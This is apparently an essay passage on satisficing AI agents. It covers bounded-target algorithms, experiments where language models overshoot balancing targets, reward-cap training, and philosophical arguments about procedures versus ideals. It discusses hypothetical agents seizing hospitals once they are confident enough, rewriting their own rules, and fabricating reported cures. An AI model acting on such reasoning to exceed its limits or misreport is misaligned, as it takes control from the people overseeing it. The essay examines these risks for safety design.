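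The algorithm's guarantee about expected totals holds for environments with finitely many situations that never repeat, and it requires a correct model of what each action leads to. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, as long as the reference plans are easy to find. Dima and his co-authors couldn't prove that they are, so they ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in random environments with about a million possible endings. With d quantities, the agent needed to try fewer than 2d + 1 plans on average, which is 17 for eight quantities. They also ran the algorithm on a five-by-five grid, where the acceptable region shrank smoothly over ten steps and the final target was still inside the original region. The algorithm therefore works as intended in small environments with a complete and correct model, but these tests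 don't establish how it would behave in a setting such as a hospital.

Having several quantities helps with Armstrong's objection that an agent could stay within its range by mixing a small chance of an extreme plan with doing nothing. The 2024 algorithm can treat the probability of an event as one of its quantities, so the charity could require that the probability of a takeover be at most 0.00001. That would rule out the plan with a 0.0006 chance of taking over every hospital. But this depends on the agent's model identifying takeovers correctly, which is where the Goodhart problem would reappear.

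An upper limit on cures forbids the agent to aim for more, even if more patients would be easy and safe to cure. This is an obvious moral disadvantage compared with satisficing, which merely allows the agent to stop after 65 patients. The charity can avoid it by limiting the means instead. It could ask for at least 60 cures and limit the money, the computing power and the number of hospital systems the agent may control. The upper limit on cures would then be the most the agent could achieve, so the agent would start as a kind of satisficer. But because the acceptable region shrinks as the agent goes along, its later targets may still end below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

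Tying these limits to the agent's ability would be a mistake. If the agent were allowed to use 90 percent of the computing power it could obtain, the limit would grow along with the danger it was meant to contain.

### Tests of bounded targets

These designs build the limit into the decision rule. Most language models have a limit only in their instructions, if at all. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether that is enough by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple balancing tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In the easiest task, the model had to keep a single level near its target while the level drifted at random. It received a small reward for consuming and a much larger penalty for ending up too far above or below the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

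With two independent levels to balance, both models tended to drive one of them far above its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by five units nearly every time it returned to the second level. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step and was almost 11,000 above the target, so it received a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. The models couldn't have been gaming the reward, because they needed to keep to the target to score well.

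In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then gave everything to one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that they needed to balance the goals helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

Both are small models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each kind of failure occurred, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to the assumption that more is better. If the models were copying, they had no goal of maximizing anything. But a charity would have the same problem either way, because an agent that understands a limit and respects it for 40 steps can still far exceed it by step 100.

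Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, examined a different kind of limit, a cap on the reward used in training. Agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had artificial needs that built up over time, and they could earn at most 0.75 reward per attempt for relieving them. Metoyer then added a button that reset the needs. From the same starting conditions, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

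Higher reward for pressing the button does not explain this. In each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by solving the task, and the best strategies included one or two button presses along the way. The trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task rather than learning to tamper. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 produced only three successes.

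These agents were still trained to maximize their total reward, so they weren't satisficers. The experiment is relevant to low thresholds because people sometimes assume that cheating isn't a concern if it can earn only a little. A modest threshold removes the reason for an elaborate fraud but doesn't prevent a simple one, and an agent that has to report only 60 cures may find it easier to invent them than one that has to report 60,000.

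A designer might hope to teach an agent directly that it may do enough good rather than the most good possible. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small language model, each on answers that another model had revised according to one of four written constitutions. The consequentialist constitution lists satisficing as an acceptable response to worries about excessive demands. The deontological one, which is based on duties and prohibitions, states that permissible actions need not maximize the good.

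Training on either constitution made the model much safer and shifted its stated moral views in the expected direction, even when the training examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests and which moral statements they endorsed, but none gave a model a chance to stop at a good enough result. The consequentialist constitution also says that an action is right to the extent that it "promotes or maximizes the good", and we don't know whether the model would promote the good or maximize it in a long task. The study suggests that moral views can spread well beyond the examples used to teach them, so a developer who trains an agent to admire the best outcome shouldn't assume that this admiration will stay in one area.

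### The ideal and the procedure

That constitution also treats consequentialism as a test of which acts are right, not necessarily as a method for deciding what to do. An agent may follow rules of thumb if they reliably lead to better outcomes. The charity could therefore accept that curing everyone would be best, while its agent follows a limited procedure such as the authorized-means rule.

Chappell thinks "ought" has more than one legitimate meaning. In one sense, people ought to do what they have most reason to do, which for a consequentialist is whatever would be best. In another, they ought to meet a standard of minimal decency, and they deserve blame if they don't. He adds that acts between the two are simply better or worse. On this view, an agent that stopped at 90 cures can have done less than the best without having done wrong.

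Chappell gives two reasons for keeping the lower standard. People need it to hold one another to account, and flawed agents need something to fall back on when they fail to do their best. The second reason can apply even to a machine that is never tired or selfish, because it can still be wrong about what is best. A limited procedure is a sensible precaution against that.

But under the ideal, a confident agent may have to abandon the procedure. Suppose the agent believes that seizing the hospitals would produce 9,900 extra cures, and that if it is mistaken, the damage would be as bad as losing a million cures. Seizing them has the better expected result only if the agent is more than about 99 percent sure that it is right. Under the ideal, then, the agent should keep to the procedure if it is 98 percent sure but seize the hospitals if it is 99.5 percent sure. An agent that follows the procedure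 only because it leads to better outcomes will drop it as its confidence grows, and an agent with a flawed goal may be just as confident as one with a good goal.

Chappell discusses deciding how high to aim by asking which standard would have the best consequences if people aimed at it. He thinks this question has some practical interest but no special authority, and notes that asking it might not itself have the best consequences. That warning is serious for a capable agent, because an agent that reconsiders its procedure before every decision is in effect pursuing the ideal directly.

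He also doubts that procedures can rescue a theory from bad verdicts. He thinks a theory is arguably disqualified if it says that killing someone for personal gain can be justified, even if it also recommends a decision procedure that rules out such killings. The same objection applies to a standard that favours the seizure only because it ignores the harm of taking control away from people. The charity should correct such a standard as well as restrict the agent.

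It might help to prevent the agent from reconsidering the procedure. SatisfIA assumes that designers must write the decision rule into the agent by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns. That excludes a single large neural network that both predicts the world and chooses actions, as most language models do. Even then, an agent able to rewrite itself might remove the rule, and SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent could also get others to maximize on its behalf. The design with one quantity has to calculate the maximizing plan to find the highest total it could reach, so another system with access to that calculation would need to do little more than carry out the plan.

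The more promising arrangement leaves the ideal with the people and gives the agent only the procedure. The charity has most reason to get everyone cured, and deserves blame if it leaves patients ill through laziness. Its agent has a range to aim for and a list of permitted means, and doesn't have to decide whether 99,940 untreated people justify an exception. The charity can extend the list as it checks the agent's work. Meanwhile, some patients will stay ill, including some the agent could have cured safely. The number depends on how quickly people can find out whether the agent deserves more trust.
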